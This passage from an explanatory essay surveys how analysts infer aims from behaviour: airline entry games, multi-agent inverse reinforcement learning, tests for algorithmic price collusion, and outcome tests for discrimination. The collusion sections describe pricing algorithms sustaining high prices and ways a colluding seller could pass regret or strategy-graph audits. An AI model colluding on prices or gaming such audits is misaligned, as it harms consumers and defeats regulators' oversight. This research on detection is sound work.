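Liu and Lin then examined whether real data contain enough variation. They looked at American Airlines' decisions to serve routes between large US cities from 2016 to 2019, with Southwest as the rival. The data cover 2,204 route-quarters (one route in one quarter) across 241 routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the route-quarters, so there is little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent.

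The state combined three levels of demand with whether each of the two airlines had served the route in the previous quarter, which makes 12 states. Each airline had two possible actions, so there were 48 unknown payoffs. Liu and Lin compared six groups of routes and periods, which supplied 42 independent equations. Even ideal data could supply only 47, because payoffs can be identified only up to an additive constant. Besides that constant, five combinations of payoffs remained unidentified.

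Other combinations were identified in principle, but too imprecisely to be useful. Even the most precisely measurable combination involving Southwest had a 95% interval 52.7 logit units (units of log-odds) wide. American's observed choices spanned only 8.9 units, enough to go from a probability of about 1% to about 99%. Liu and Lin roughly calculate that narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information. The data were also compatible with a model in which American ignores Southwest completely, but this doesn't show that it does, because these data could hardly have revealed a difference.

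The actual situation is probably worse. The method requires American's payoffs to be the same in all six groups, but they may not be, because the groups differ in fuel prices and types of route. Liu and Lin also tried other ways of dividing the data. In three of the five versions, Southwest's behaviour varied between groups no more than chance would produce. One version used 60 states, and the typical combination of state and group contained no observations. The calculation still gave a rank of 192 out of 240, which would have looked encouraging to an analyst who checked only the rank.

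Ciliberto and Tamer found that large carriers, low-cost carriers and Southwest affect their competitors differently. They used a model without future payoffs, in which profit is a simple function of a few characteristics of the route and the airlines. Such assumptions can supply information that the data don't, so it matters how well they would suit an AI system.

### Inverse reinforcement learning in games

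Computer scientists run into the same problems when they extend inverse reinforcement learning to several agents. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) gives the simplest example of a useless answer, which is that every payoff is zero. Nobody could then gain by changing their behaviour, so any behaviour would be an equilibrium. Assuming that agents follow the logit formula excludes this answer in most cases, since agents with no preferences would choose every action equally often, but many other answers remain possible.

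Recent work has been most successful at recovering payoffs in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table describes both players' payoffs. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the players have m and n actions, one equilibrium gives m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations for nine payoffs, so the payoffs can be identified only if at most four known features describe them and the equations are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, the method estimates the set of all payoffs that fit the observed behavior. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also estimates how randomly the players behave, but has to assume the overall size of the payoff parameters.

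Companies in a market are rarely in a zero-sum game, because they can all gain from higher prices. When a game isn't zero-sum, researchers often set a more modest goal. For example, *MA-UITD* (2026) looks for a representative reward for each agent and doesn't claim to find the true one.

*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) obtains a stronger result by observing the same agents in different groups. In its model, an agent's total reward is its own reward plus λ times the average of the other agents' own rewards. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 cares as much about the others as about itself, and one with a negative λ wants to harm them.

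Suppose a cook passes ingredients to a colleague, who gains 4. The cook might enjoy passing them, with an own reward of 2, or might have no own reward but place a weight λ of 0.5 on the colleague's gain. Either way, the cook's total reward is 2. If the cook then works with someone who gains nothing from the ingredients, the total is still 2 under the first explanation but 0 under the second. The analyst can learn how much each colleague gains from that colleague's own choices.

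Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and its partners' behaviour changes the dynamics it faces in the right way, the data identify λ exactly and each agent's own reward up to a constant. In the best case, three groups are enough to observe every agent twice. Two groups per agent seems very few compared with Liu and Lin's counts, but the result relies on the assumption that an agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action. This excludes payoffs that depend directly on a rival's simultaneous action, such as the 10 and 0 in the delivery example.

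The idea was tested in a simulated kitchen where three slightly antisocial chefs worked in pairs. Estimation errors are scaled so that random guessing scores 1. With the same total amount of data, observing all three pairs instead of one cut the error in λ from 0.076 to 0.008, and the error in the chefs' own rewards from 0.225 to 0.016. The estimates were then used to build an AI partner with an adjustable level of altruism. With an existing method that learned from a single pair, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the human-like chef, and sometimes made things worse, because the AI had an inaccurate estimate of the chef's rewards.

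The proof also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and that each agent has the same λ towards all the others. Both assumptions are doubtful in a market. Companies hide their costs and plans from each other, and a pricing system might compete mildly with one company while trying to ruin another. Observing the system against different competitors would then confuse changes in the dynamics with changes in its λ.

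Even someone who knew every agent's reward couldn't always predict what the agents would do together. Villin and Dimitrakakis state that the logit equilibria in their model are unique for given rewards, but this isn't true of games in general. De Paula describes two players who each lose 3.5 by acting alone and gain 7 by acting together, with random shocks of the logit kind. The game has three equilibria in which both players behave alike, acting about 5% of the time in one, 20% in another and nearly always in the third. An analyst who knew these payoffs could calculate how either player would respond to a given partner, but not which equilibrium the two would reach in a new market.

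## Can prices show whether pricing algorithms collude or compete?

Economists were trying to infer sellers' aims from market data long before algorithms set prices, and their test is probably the best developed of its kind. They call the way firms set prices relative to one another "conduct". Each firm might pursue its own profit, or the firms might maximise their joint profit, as a cartel would. High prices alone don't show collusion, because competitive firms with high costs also charge high prices, and outsiders rarely know a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

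### Rotating the demand curve

Suppose demand in a market is P = 100 − Q, and an analyst sees a price of 60 and a quantity of 40. Competitive firms with a marginal cost of 20 + Q would produce this outcome. They take the price as given and sell until it equals their marginal cost:

100 − Q = 20 + Q, so Q = 40.

A cartel with a constant marginal cost of 20 would produce it too. A cartel knows that selling more lowers the price of every unit, so it sells until its marginal cost equals the extra revenue from one more unit, which is 100 − 2Q:

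100 − 2Q = 20, so Q = 40.

Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, showed that growth in demand isn't enough to distinguish collusion from competition, but a rotation of the demand curve is.

| Demand | Competitive firms | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | Q = 40, P = 60 | Q = 40, P = 60 |
| P = 120 − Q (higher intercept) | Q = 50, P = 70 | Q = 50, P = 70 |
| P = 140 − 2Q (rotated) | Q = 40, P = 60 | Q = 30, P = 80 |

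The rotated curve is steeper but still passes through the original price and quantity. Competitive firms keep the same price and output because demand still meets their marginal cost at that point. The cartel raises its price because it now loses fewer sales for each dollar it adds. It would keep charging 60 only if its marginal cost fell from 20 to −20 at the moment demand rotated. Bresnahan suggests that a change in the price of a substitute could rotate demand this way, while a change in income might only shift it.

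Firms may also do something in between. Economists describe this with a conduct parameter θ, which is 0 for perfect competition and 1 for a cartel. If b is the steepness of the demand curve, firms sell until

P − θbQ = marginal cost.

If marginal cost is 20 + cQ, the analyst can infer only that θ + c = 1 from the first two demand curves. Half-collusive firms with a marginal cost of 20 + 0.5Q would therefore fit the data as well as the other two cases. Those firms would charge about 71 under the rotated curve, and the analyst could then work out both θ and c.

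The rotation has to change both the slope and the intercept of demand. Suppose that demand instead becomes P = 100 − 0.6Q, which is flatter but has the same intercept. The competitive firms now sell 50 at a price of 70. A cartel with a marginal cost of 2Q − 60 would do the same, and it would also have chosen the original price and quantity. *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* (Matsumura and Otani, 2026) proves that conduct can be identified if and only if demand can rotate in the required way. This corrects a 1982 theorem by Lawrence Lau that economists had treated as the general version of Bresnahan's result. The new proof assumes that the analyst knows the demand curve and that whatever rotates it doesn't affect costs.

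Real data are noisier, so a test may fail to reject competition only because it has too little data. *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data* (2023) examines how this risk depends on the number of markets, the number of firms and the strength of the rotation.

### When a markup looks like a cost

Corts (1999), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, argues that estimates of θ can be badly wrong if firms keep prices high through repeated dealings with each other. As Genesove and Mullin explain in their study of the sugar industry, economists estimate θ from how the markup, the gap between price and marginal cost, responds to changes in demand, and that response may not reveal how large the markup is.

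As an extreme example, suppose a cartel with a constant marginal cost of 20 always charges 50, because at any higher price its members would start undercutting each other. Its markup is 30, but its price doesn't respond to any shift or rotation of demand. An analyst who can't see costs would conclude that the firms are perfectly competitive and have a marginal cost of 50.

*Estimation of competitive conduct when firms are efficiently colluding* (Puller, 2009) offers a partial solution. When the temptation to cheat is strong, a cartel has to charge less than it would like, which adds a term to its pricing equation. The usual estimates omit this term, which changes over time but is the same for every member in a given period. An analyst with firm-level data can therefore remove it by comparing firms within each period. The method assumes that firms collude as profitably as they can without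 anyone cheating, and it may fail for other kinds of long-run pricing strategy.

### Testing one model against another

Many economists now compare specific models of conduct instead of estimating θ. In 2014, Steven Berry and Philip Haile set out conditions for doing this in markets where firms sell different products. Once the analyst knows demand, each model of conduct implies a marginal cost for every observed price. If something changes that doesn't affect the firm's costs, any model whose implied cost at a given output changes must be wrong.

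In the example above, suppose the price stays at 60 when demand rotates. The competitive model implies a marginal cost of 60 both before and after. The cartel model implies 20 before and −20 after, so the analyst can reject the cartel model. If the implied cost had stayed constant under both models, the two would still be observationally equivalent. The test therefore needs an instrument, a variable that changes markups differently under the two models but has no effect on costs.

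No model fits real data perfectly, so researchers often compare models with the Rivers–Vuong test, which measures how closely each model's implied costs follow the instruments and checks whether one model does significantly worse. The test can be informative even if both models are somewhat wrong, but it may also favour the better of two bad models. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) used an earlier test of this general kind to investigate a suspected price war. The collusive model passed the test for 1954 and 1956, and the competitive model passed for 1955.

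Hong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *An Instrumental Variables Approach to Testing Firm Conduct under a Bertrand-Nash Framework*, propose a way to test for collusion without estimating demand. A firm that colludes with another should respond to changes in its partner's products much as it responds to changes in its own, so they check whether assuming collusion or competition predicts prices better. In South Korea's car market, they found that brands with the same parent company maximised their joint profit, but they found no price collusion between companies. They also found none among instant noodle makers, which the competition authority had suspected of colluding. These results agree with court rulings.

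### Testing rental software

The same approach applies to apartment buildings that share pricing software. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) report in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* that Calder-Wang and Kim associate the use of such software, including RealPage's products, with higher US rents during economic recoveries. Those higher rents could reflect either possibility in the subtitle of Calder-Wang and Kim's working paper, "efficiency gains or price coordination". The software may help managers notice rising demand sooner, or it may set rents as if one landlord owned all the buildings.

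A conduct test would compare a model in which each building maximises its own profit with one in which the software's users maximise their joint profit. Suppose two neighbouring buildings use the software, and the number of apartments the first one lets is

150 − 0.1 × its own rent + 0.05 × its neighbour's rent.

The neighbour has the same kind of demand. Both buildings charge $2,000 a month and let 50 apartments each. In the own-profit model, the markup is the number of apartments let divided by 0.1, or $500, so letting one more apartment must cost $1,500. In the joint-profit model, half of the tenants who leave one building move to the other, so each building's markup is $500 plus half of the other's markup. Each markup is therefore $1,000, and letting one more apartment must cost $1,000.

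Now the neighbour renovates and becomes more popular. It charges $2,200 and lets 70 apartments, while the first building charges $2,050 and lets 55. The two models now imply different things about the first building's costs:

| Model | Implied cost before | Implied cost after |
|---|---|---|
| Own profit | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Joint profit | $1,000 | $850 |

A renovation next door shouldn't make it $150 cheaper to let an apartment in the first building, so these rents favour the own-profit model. If the joint-profit model had implied steadier costs, the rents would have favoured coordination.

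To draw this conclusion, the analyst has to know how readily tenants move between the buildings, and that the renovation didn't affect the first building's costs, for example by making local repair workers more expensive. Because the first building now lets five more apartments, the analyst also has to rule out that its marginal cost falls steeply as it fills up. Real managers might also coordinate only partly, which neither model includes.

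Mizuta and Nishiwaki, in *Analyzing Collusion Using Set-Identified Marginal Cost Functions*, are more cautious about costs. They keep every set of cost parameters consistent with the instruments and use those sets to screen for collusion. But even if the joint-profit model clearly fit better, that would show only that the rents look coordinated, not that anyone had built the software to coordinate them.

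### High prices by accident

Algorithms can also reach high prices without having them as an objective. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimated earnings for each price and updates the entry for the price it just charged. At first it experiments with different prices, and later it always charges the one with the highest entry.

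In a simplified example, two firms each earn 5 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each firm has an entry for each price, and all entries start at zero. If both firms happen to try the high price first, its entry rises above zero while the entry for the low price stays at zero. If they stop experimenting before either has tried the low price, they will charge the high price forever without learning that undercutting earns 8.

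Chica and colleagues prove that pricing algorithms can get stuck at a high price with any number of firms and prices. The firms don't communicate or punish each other, and nobody instructs them to collude. By the same reasoning, the algorithms can get stuck at the competitive price, so identical algorithms in identical markets may end up with different prices by chance. The proof shows that high prices are possible, but not that they are likely. Its lower bound on their probability counts only one path, on which every firm charges the high price in every period of experimentation.

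Sellers can also end up with high prices because they ignore their rivals. In a simulation by Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, each of two sellers faces demand of

2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price,

plus random noise, and has no costs. The competitive price is about 1.56 and the cartel price is about 2.08. Each seller estimates demand from its own prices and sales only. If the two prices happen to move together, a seller that raises its price by 1 seems to lose only 0.6 in sales, because its rival's increase sends some customers back. It then believes that the best price is 2.5 / (2 × 0.6), which is the cartel price. In three runs with the same settings, prices ended up near the competitive level, near the cartel level and somewhere in between.

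This outcome is fragile. Wu and Zeevi prove that prices become competitive if the sellers keep experimenting enough. They also prove that sellers who take their rivals' prices into account earn more than those who don't, so firms that notice this have a reason to start doing so.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that very high prices require the algorithms' designers to cooperate. They gave two designers 1,000 possible settings each for a Q-learning algorithm, including how fast it learns and how often it experiments, and simulated all million pairs. When each designer chose the best settings given the other's choice, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that served the designers' joint interest.

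If real designers behaved this way, a very high price would be some evidence of cooperation between them. But the argument assumes that they tune their algorithms against each other and care about profits while the algorithms are still learning. A company that uses a vendor's default settings does neither. It's also unclear how well these Q-learning results apply to real markets, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

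### Auditing for regret

Since prices alone reveal so little, some researchers propose that regulators collect data from the algorithms themselves. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, would test whether a seller could easily have earned more. Their measure is called calibrated regret. For every price the seller used, an auditor finds the price that would have earned the most on the same occasions, with rivals' prices unchanged. Regret is the average profit the seller missed by not making these replacements:

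regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(p)) − u(p)],

where u is profit in a given round, T is the number of rounds and σ is a rule that replaces each price p with another. A seller in a cartel normally has high regret, because it could gain by undercutting the others.

Looking at each price separately makes the test harder to cheat. In one of the paper's examples, two sellers collude at a price of 0.66, but one can recognise customers who won't pay much and charges them 0.30. No single price would have earned this seller more overall, so a simpler test would find no regret. The calibrated test detects that the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

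The auditor needs a log of the seller's prices and sales, and of the probability with which the algorithm chose each possible price, but doesn't need the code or any data from rivals. The probabilities matter because an algorithm that occasionally tries another price at random gives a fair sample of what would have happened at that price. The original audit works only if the algorithm gives every price some chance. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller never tries. Both versions need a lot of data, so they suit online markets with frequent sales.

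A seller passes if its regret is low for at least one cost that the regulator considers plausible. A colluding seller can therefore pass if its prices would be competitive at a higher plausible cost, which is the same problem as with the cartel that always charged 50. In a simulation in the 2025 paper, two Q-learning algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's algorithm was given its true cost of 0.1, at which its estimated regret was about 0.012. At a cost of 0.3, its estimated regret was about 0.003. With a pass mark of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator thought that 0.3 was plausible.

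A pass also applies only to the period audited. A seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one passes if the competitive one comes up. Hartline and colleagues defend this by arguing that no one can tell from observable data what the algorithm would have done otherwise.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a seller aims to collude. An algorithm that is bad at maximising profit also has high regret. So does a patient seller that pursues only its own profit but avoids undercutting because its rivals would retaliate. Avoiding undercutting for this reason can be an equilibrium in repeated play, but Hartline and colleagues deliberately count it as collusion. The test is therefore better at detecting behaviour that regulators might want to ban than at revealing the seller's aim.

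### Asking what the algorithm would do

Eschenbaum and Meylahn suggest examining how algorithms would respond to prices that haven't occurred. An auditor takes a fixed copy of each firm's algorithm and finds the price it would charge after every combination of last period's prices. The auditor then draws a graph with a point for each combination and an arrow from each point to the combination that would follow.

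With two firms and three possible prices, there are nine combinations. In a simple competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to both firms charging the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, any departure from the high price is followed by a punishment round of low prices and then a return to the high price. Eight of the nine combinations therefore either are the punishment or lead to it. An auditor can see this bottleneck in the graph without knowing which prices are high or low, or anything about costs or demand.

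Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested this on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms with 15 possible prices each. The size of the largest bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with a profit measure that is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the cartel level. When they gave algorithms that had learned to collude new partners, the average of this measure fell from 0.65 to 0.14. High prices therefore depended on the particular pairing, and an auditor who examined only one of the two algorithms could miss this.

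The auditor needs to query every firm's algorithm and check that the copies match those in use. The number of possible queries grows quickly with the number of firms. Two firms with 15 prices each have 225 combinations, while five firms have 759,375. The method also assumes that the algorithms have stopped learning and always set the same price in the same situation, which may not be true of real pricing systems. There is no established cut-off for a suspicious graph, and a bottleneck may have an innocent explanation, such as an operational constraint.

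A pass would mean the auditor found no sign of punishment followed by a return to high prices. But firms could instead sustain high prices by threatening to charge low prices forever after any undercutting. Of the 101 equilibria in the three-price game, 28 look competitive on the graph, but 27 of those contain a hidden high-price outcome that relies on this threat. Learning algorithms rarely produced this pattern in the experiments.

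Firms that always charge the high price, whatever happened before, would also pass, because all the arrows on their graph would lead straight to one outcome, just as they do under competition. A regret audit could catch these firms, since each could earn more by undercutting, but only if the regulator knew their costs fairly well.

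## Can unequal outcomes show that a decision-maker is biased?

A regret audit looks for profit a seller has passed up, and economists look for prejudice in a similar way. In 1957, Gary Becker argued that people who discriminate act as if they were willing to pay to do so. For example, a lender who dislikes a group turns away some members who would have repaid, and loses the interest.

The simplest test for bias in lending is a benchmark test, which compares how often each group gets loans. But one group's approval rate may be lower because of differences in income or debt that the lender sees and the analyst doesn't. Becker proposed an outcome test, which compares how the loans turn out. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose chance of repaying is above some cutoff. Marginal borrowers, who only just qualify, repay at about the cutoff rate. If they repay 70% of the time in group A and 80%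 in group B, the lender is holding group B to a higher standard and could make more money by lending to fewer people in group A and more in group B.

If marginal borrowers in one group repay more often than those in the other, animus would explain the gap. A lender with animus predicts repayment correctly but demands more from a group it dislikes. Inaccurate beliefs would also explain the gap, because a lender that underestimates how often group B repays will reject good borrowers without disliking anyone. In accurate statistical discrimination, a lender uses group membership to make correct predictions and then applies the same cutoff to everyone. This may be illegal, but it doesn't create a gap in repayment between marginal borrowers.

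### Why averages mislead

Loan records usually show who repaid but not who only just qualified, so analysts often compare the average repayment rate of all borrowers in each group. These averages also depend on how many borrowers are far above the cutoff, a problem called inframarginality. In the table, each group has 1,000 applicants, and each applicant's true chance of repaying is 70%, 80% or 90%.

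| Lender | Group | Applicants at 70% | At 80% | At 90% | Lender's cutoff | Average repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | A | 600 | 300 | 100 | 80% | 82.5% |
| Unbiased | B | 200 | 200 | 600 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Biased | A | 250 | 250 | 500 | 70% | 82.5% |
| Biased | B | 600 | 300 | 100 | 80% | 82.5% |

The unbiased lender applies one cutoff to everyone, but its group B borrowers repay more often because more of them are very safe. An analyst who compared average repayment rates would wrongly suspect bias against group B. The biased lender holds group B to a higher standard, yet its averages are the same as the unbiased lender's.

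Average rates can even suggest bias against the wrong group. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) describe two hypothetical situations in which police officers search cars for drugs or weapons. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find something in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In the first situation, officers search red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be carrying something and blue drivers who are at least 35% likely, so they are harsher on red drivers. In the second, the cutoff is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they are harsher on blue drivers. The rates are the same because innocent and guilty blue drivers are easier to tell apart in the second situation. The two situations are observationally equivalent to an analyst who has only these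 rates.

### What if drivers respond to the police?

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, argue that average success rates can still be informative if drivers respond to the police. Suppose that a search is worthwhile to an officer only if the chance of finding drugs is at least 30%. If drivers of some type carried drugs more often than that, officers would search all of them, and those drivers would stop carrying drugs. If they carried drugs less often, officers would not search them, and more of them would start. In equilibrium, exactly 30% of every type carry drugs, and officers search some drivers of each type at random. The average success rate therefore equals the marginal one.

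Search rates can still differ between groups without prejudice. Suppose drivers who carry drugs lose 40 if officers search them. If officers don't search them, they gain 10 in one group and 20 in the other. Drivers in the first group are indifferent about carrying drugs when officers search 20% of them, because 10 × 0.8 = 40 × 0.2. Drivers in the second group are indifferent when officers search a third of them, because 20 × 2/3 = 40 × 1/3. Officers search the second group much more than the first, but 30% of searches succeed in both. If officers were prejudiced against one group and willing to search its members for a 20% chance of success, the success rate for that group would fall to 20%.

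In Maryland, police searched African-American drivers much more often than white drivers, but Knowles and colleagues found that the success rates of those searches were consistent with no prejudice against African-Americans. This conclusion depends on an assumption about what officers want. If they value only large drug finds, the same data suggest a bias against white drivers.

The model also makes the strong assumption that drivers know how likely the police are to search them. In a follow-up also called *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, Dharmapala and Ross extended the model to include two levels of offence and offenders whom the police never observe. The Maryland data were then consistent with prejudice against African-American men, no prejudice, or prejudice in the opposite direction, depending on the type of equilibrium. An analyst who doesn't know which equilibrium drivers and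 officers have reached therefore can't use these data to tell whether the police were prejudiced.

In 2006, Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang replied with a test that compares officers of different races and doesn't assume that drivers respond to the chance of being searched. Officers who are simply keener on searching should search drivers of every race more often than their colleagues. If white officers search black drivers more often than black officers do, but search white drivers less often, then at least some officers treat drivers differently because of race. But as Simoiu and colleagues point out, this test can't detect a prejudice that officers of all races share.

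### Estimating the cutoffs

Simoiu and colleagues try to estimate the cutoffs. Their threshold test assumes that an officer estimates the probability that each driver is carrying something illegal, and searches the driver if it exceeds a cutoff for the driver's race. They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

For each race in each department, the data contain a search rate and a success rate. But the model has three unknowns, which are the cutoff and two numbers that describe how the probabilities vary between drivers. With four racial groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and only 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues assume that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. To reduce the number of unknowns, they also assume that each curve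 combines a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. This leaves 606 unknowns, few enough to estimate.

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

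The estimates suggest that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker suspicion than white drivers. The simpler benchmark and outcome tests disagreed in 42 of the 100 departments about whether officers were biased against black or white drivers. In Raleigh, for example, officers searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, but found contraband in 16% of searches of black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers, while the threshold test suggests bias against black drivers, with a cutoff of 6% for them and 9% for white drivers. One possible explanation is that some black drivers had contraband in plain view. Those searches usually succeed, so they raise the average success rate whatever the cutoff is.

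Simoiu and colleagues still found a gap in the search cutoff between white drivers and both black and Hispanic drivers when they analysed the data separately by year, time of day, age and gender. They also replaced race with the day of the week, which shouldn't affect the cutoff much, and found only small differences between days. But they couldn't check whether officers suspected more serious crimes when they stopped black and Hispanic drivers, which might justify searching on weaker suspicion.

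A more basic worry is that the answer depends on the assumed curves. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) acknowledge that the threshold test, which Goel helped develop, is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't identify its estimates. Splitting the data by year or age doesn't address the problem, because every analysis uses the same kind of curve.

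### Combining the two simple tests

Gaebler and Goel propose a test that doesn't assume a particular curve. It indicates discrimination against a group only if its members get loans less often and those who get them repay more often. The analyst doesn't need to know which group contains the better risks. If group B does, its members would get loans more often under equal cutoffs, so if they get them less often, they must face a higher cutoff. If group B contains the worse risks, its borrowers would repay less often under equal cutoffs, so if they repay more often, they must again face a higher cutoff.

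In the lending table, the unbiased lender approves 80% of group B and 40% of group A, so the combined test correctly doesn't flag it for bias against group B. But the test also fails to detect the biased lender, which approves only 40% of group B and all of group A. That lender's borrowers repay equally often in both groups, so the result is inconclusive.

The proof assumes that one group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily as the chance of repayment increases. This condition can fail if it is much easier to tell good risks from bad ones in one group, as with the blue drivers in Simoiu and colleagues' second situation. The combined test would wrongly indicate that officers there were harsher on red drivers. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bar exams, reoffending and police stops, but they had to estimate people's risks from less information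 than the original decision-makers had.

They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker suspicion than Black people.

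### Animus or a mistaken belief?

An analyst who knows that two groups face different standards may still be unable to tell why. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, shows this with a model of judges who decide which defendants to release before trial. Suppose judges predict a defendant's risk by averaging the mean risk of the defendant's group with a noisy impression of the individual. One judge predicts accurately, but releases members of group A with a predicted risk of up to 30 and members of group B only up to 20. Another judge has a limit of 30 for everyone, but believes that group B's mean risk is 20 points higher than it is. Since the mean counts for half of the prediction, this error adds 10 points to the predicted risk of everyone in group B, so the two judges release the same people.

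For this reason, Bohren, Haggag, Imas and Pope, whose work Hull draws on, describe inaccurate statistical discrimination as an identification problem. Showing both judges accurate figures for group B would be one way to tell them apart. The judge with the mistaken belief might then release more people, while the judge with the taste against group B would have no reason to change.

Hull also shows that outcomes can sometimes rule out animus combined with accurate predictions. If a judge ranks defendants accurately by risk, the extra people released when the judge becomes more lenient should be riskier than those already released. If they are safer, the judge's predictions must be wrong, or the judge must be considering something besides this risk.

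Accurate predictions don't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) studied whether New York City judges treated white and Black defendants differently when the defendants had the same potential for misconduct. They attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates to this discrimination, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. An outcome test can't detect statistical discrimination, so a judge who passes one may still be breaking the law.

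### When marginal cases mislead

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that knowing the marginal cases perfectly may still not be enough. Suppose that a judge takes more risks with people who have held a job for longer, because jail would cost them more. For someone who has held a job for v years, the judge accepts a risk of misconduct of up to 10 + 2v percent, whichever group they belong to. The actual risks are

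40 − 3v percent in group A

30 − 3v percent in group B.

In group A, the risk equals the limit at six years of work, when both are 22%. In group B, they are equal at four years, when both are 18%. Since the marginal member of group B is safer, an outcome test suggests bias against group B. Yet the judge applies the same limit to any two people who have worked for the same length of time. The problem would remain even if people in both groups had identical work histories.

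Canay and colleagues prove that in a model this flexible, an outcome test can make an unbiased judge look biased, a biased judge look unbiased, or bias against one group look like bias against the other. The test becomes valid if the cutoff depends only on the decision-maker, the group, and characteristics the analyst can also see. That condition is plausible for a loan officer who is paid to maximise profit and uses detailed records. It is less plausible for a bail judge, who may care about a defendant's job and family or make larger mistakes about some defendants than others. Even when the test is valid, it doesn't show whether a difference in cutoffs comes from tastes, costs or prediction errors.

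Hull defends the test on the weaker claim that if marginal outcomes differ, the judge can't be ranking defendants by an accurate prediction of misconduct, whatever information the judge has. That is true in the employment example, because the judge also considers jobs. But Hull calls any such departure "racial bias", even though this judge would treat two people identically if they differed only in their group. It seems clearer to say the test shows that the judge's decisions don't follow from accurate predictions of misconduct. This could matter to a court that has told judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but it isn't evidence of animus.

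### When people adapt to an announced rule

In *Outcome Tests for Policies*, Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) identify another way for an unbiased decision-maker to fail the test. Suppose a lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. It breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, because 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If the cutoff doesn't affect how people in group A behave, the lender should keep approving them until the marginal borrower has an 80% chance of repaying.

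Now suppose that people in group B prepare less carefully when loans are easier to get. If the lender relaxes the cutoff enough to make 100 more loans, five other borrowers who would have repaid will default. Each of them turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 4, so the lender loses 25 in total. The new loans have to earn at least 25 to make up for this, which means that 85 of the 100 borrowers must repay:

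85 × 1 − 15 × 4 = 25.

The lender therefore stops lending to group B when marginal borrowers have an 85% chance of repaying. An outcome test would suggest that the lender is biased against group B, although it cares only about profit in both groups. Someone in group B with an 82% chance of repaying could still reasonably complain, since a person with the same chance in group A would get a loan, but the refusal wouldn't show that the lender disliked group B.

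This result depends on the lender committing to a rule before applicants decide how to prepare. If the lender judged each application on arrival, it would take applicants' preparation as given and approve everyone above 80%, and the test would be valid. The police officers in Knowles and colleagues' model decide this way, so drivers' responses don't invalidate that test.

An algorithm is often a commitment of this kind, because an institution chooses it in advance and people can learn how it works. Lee and colleagues mention automated loan decisions and CV-scanning software. They derive a corrected test, but it requires an estimate of how strongly each group's behaviour responds to the cutoff. It also requires the rates at which the rule wrongly rejects and wrongly accepts people, because people's incentives depend on how the rule treats the whole group.

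### Ranking and scoring algorithms

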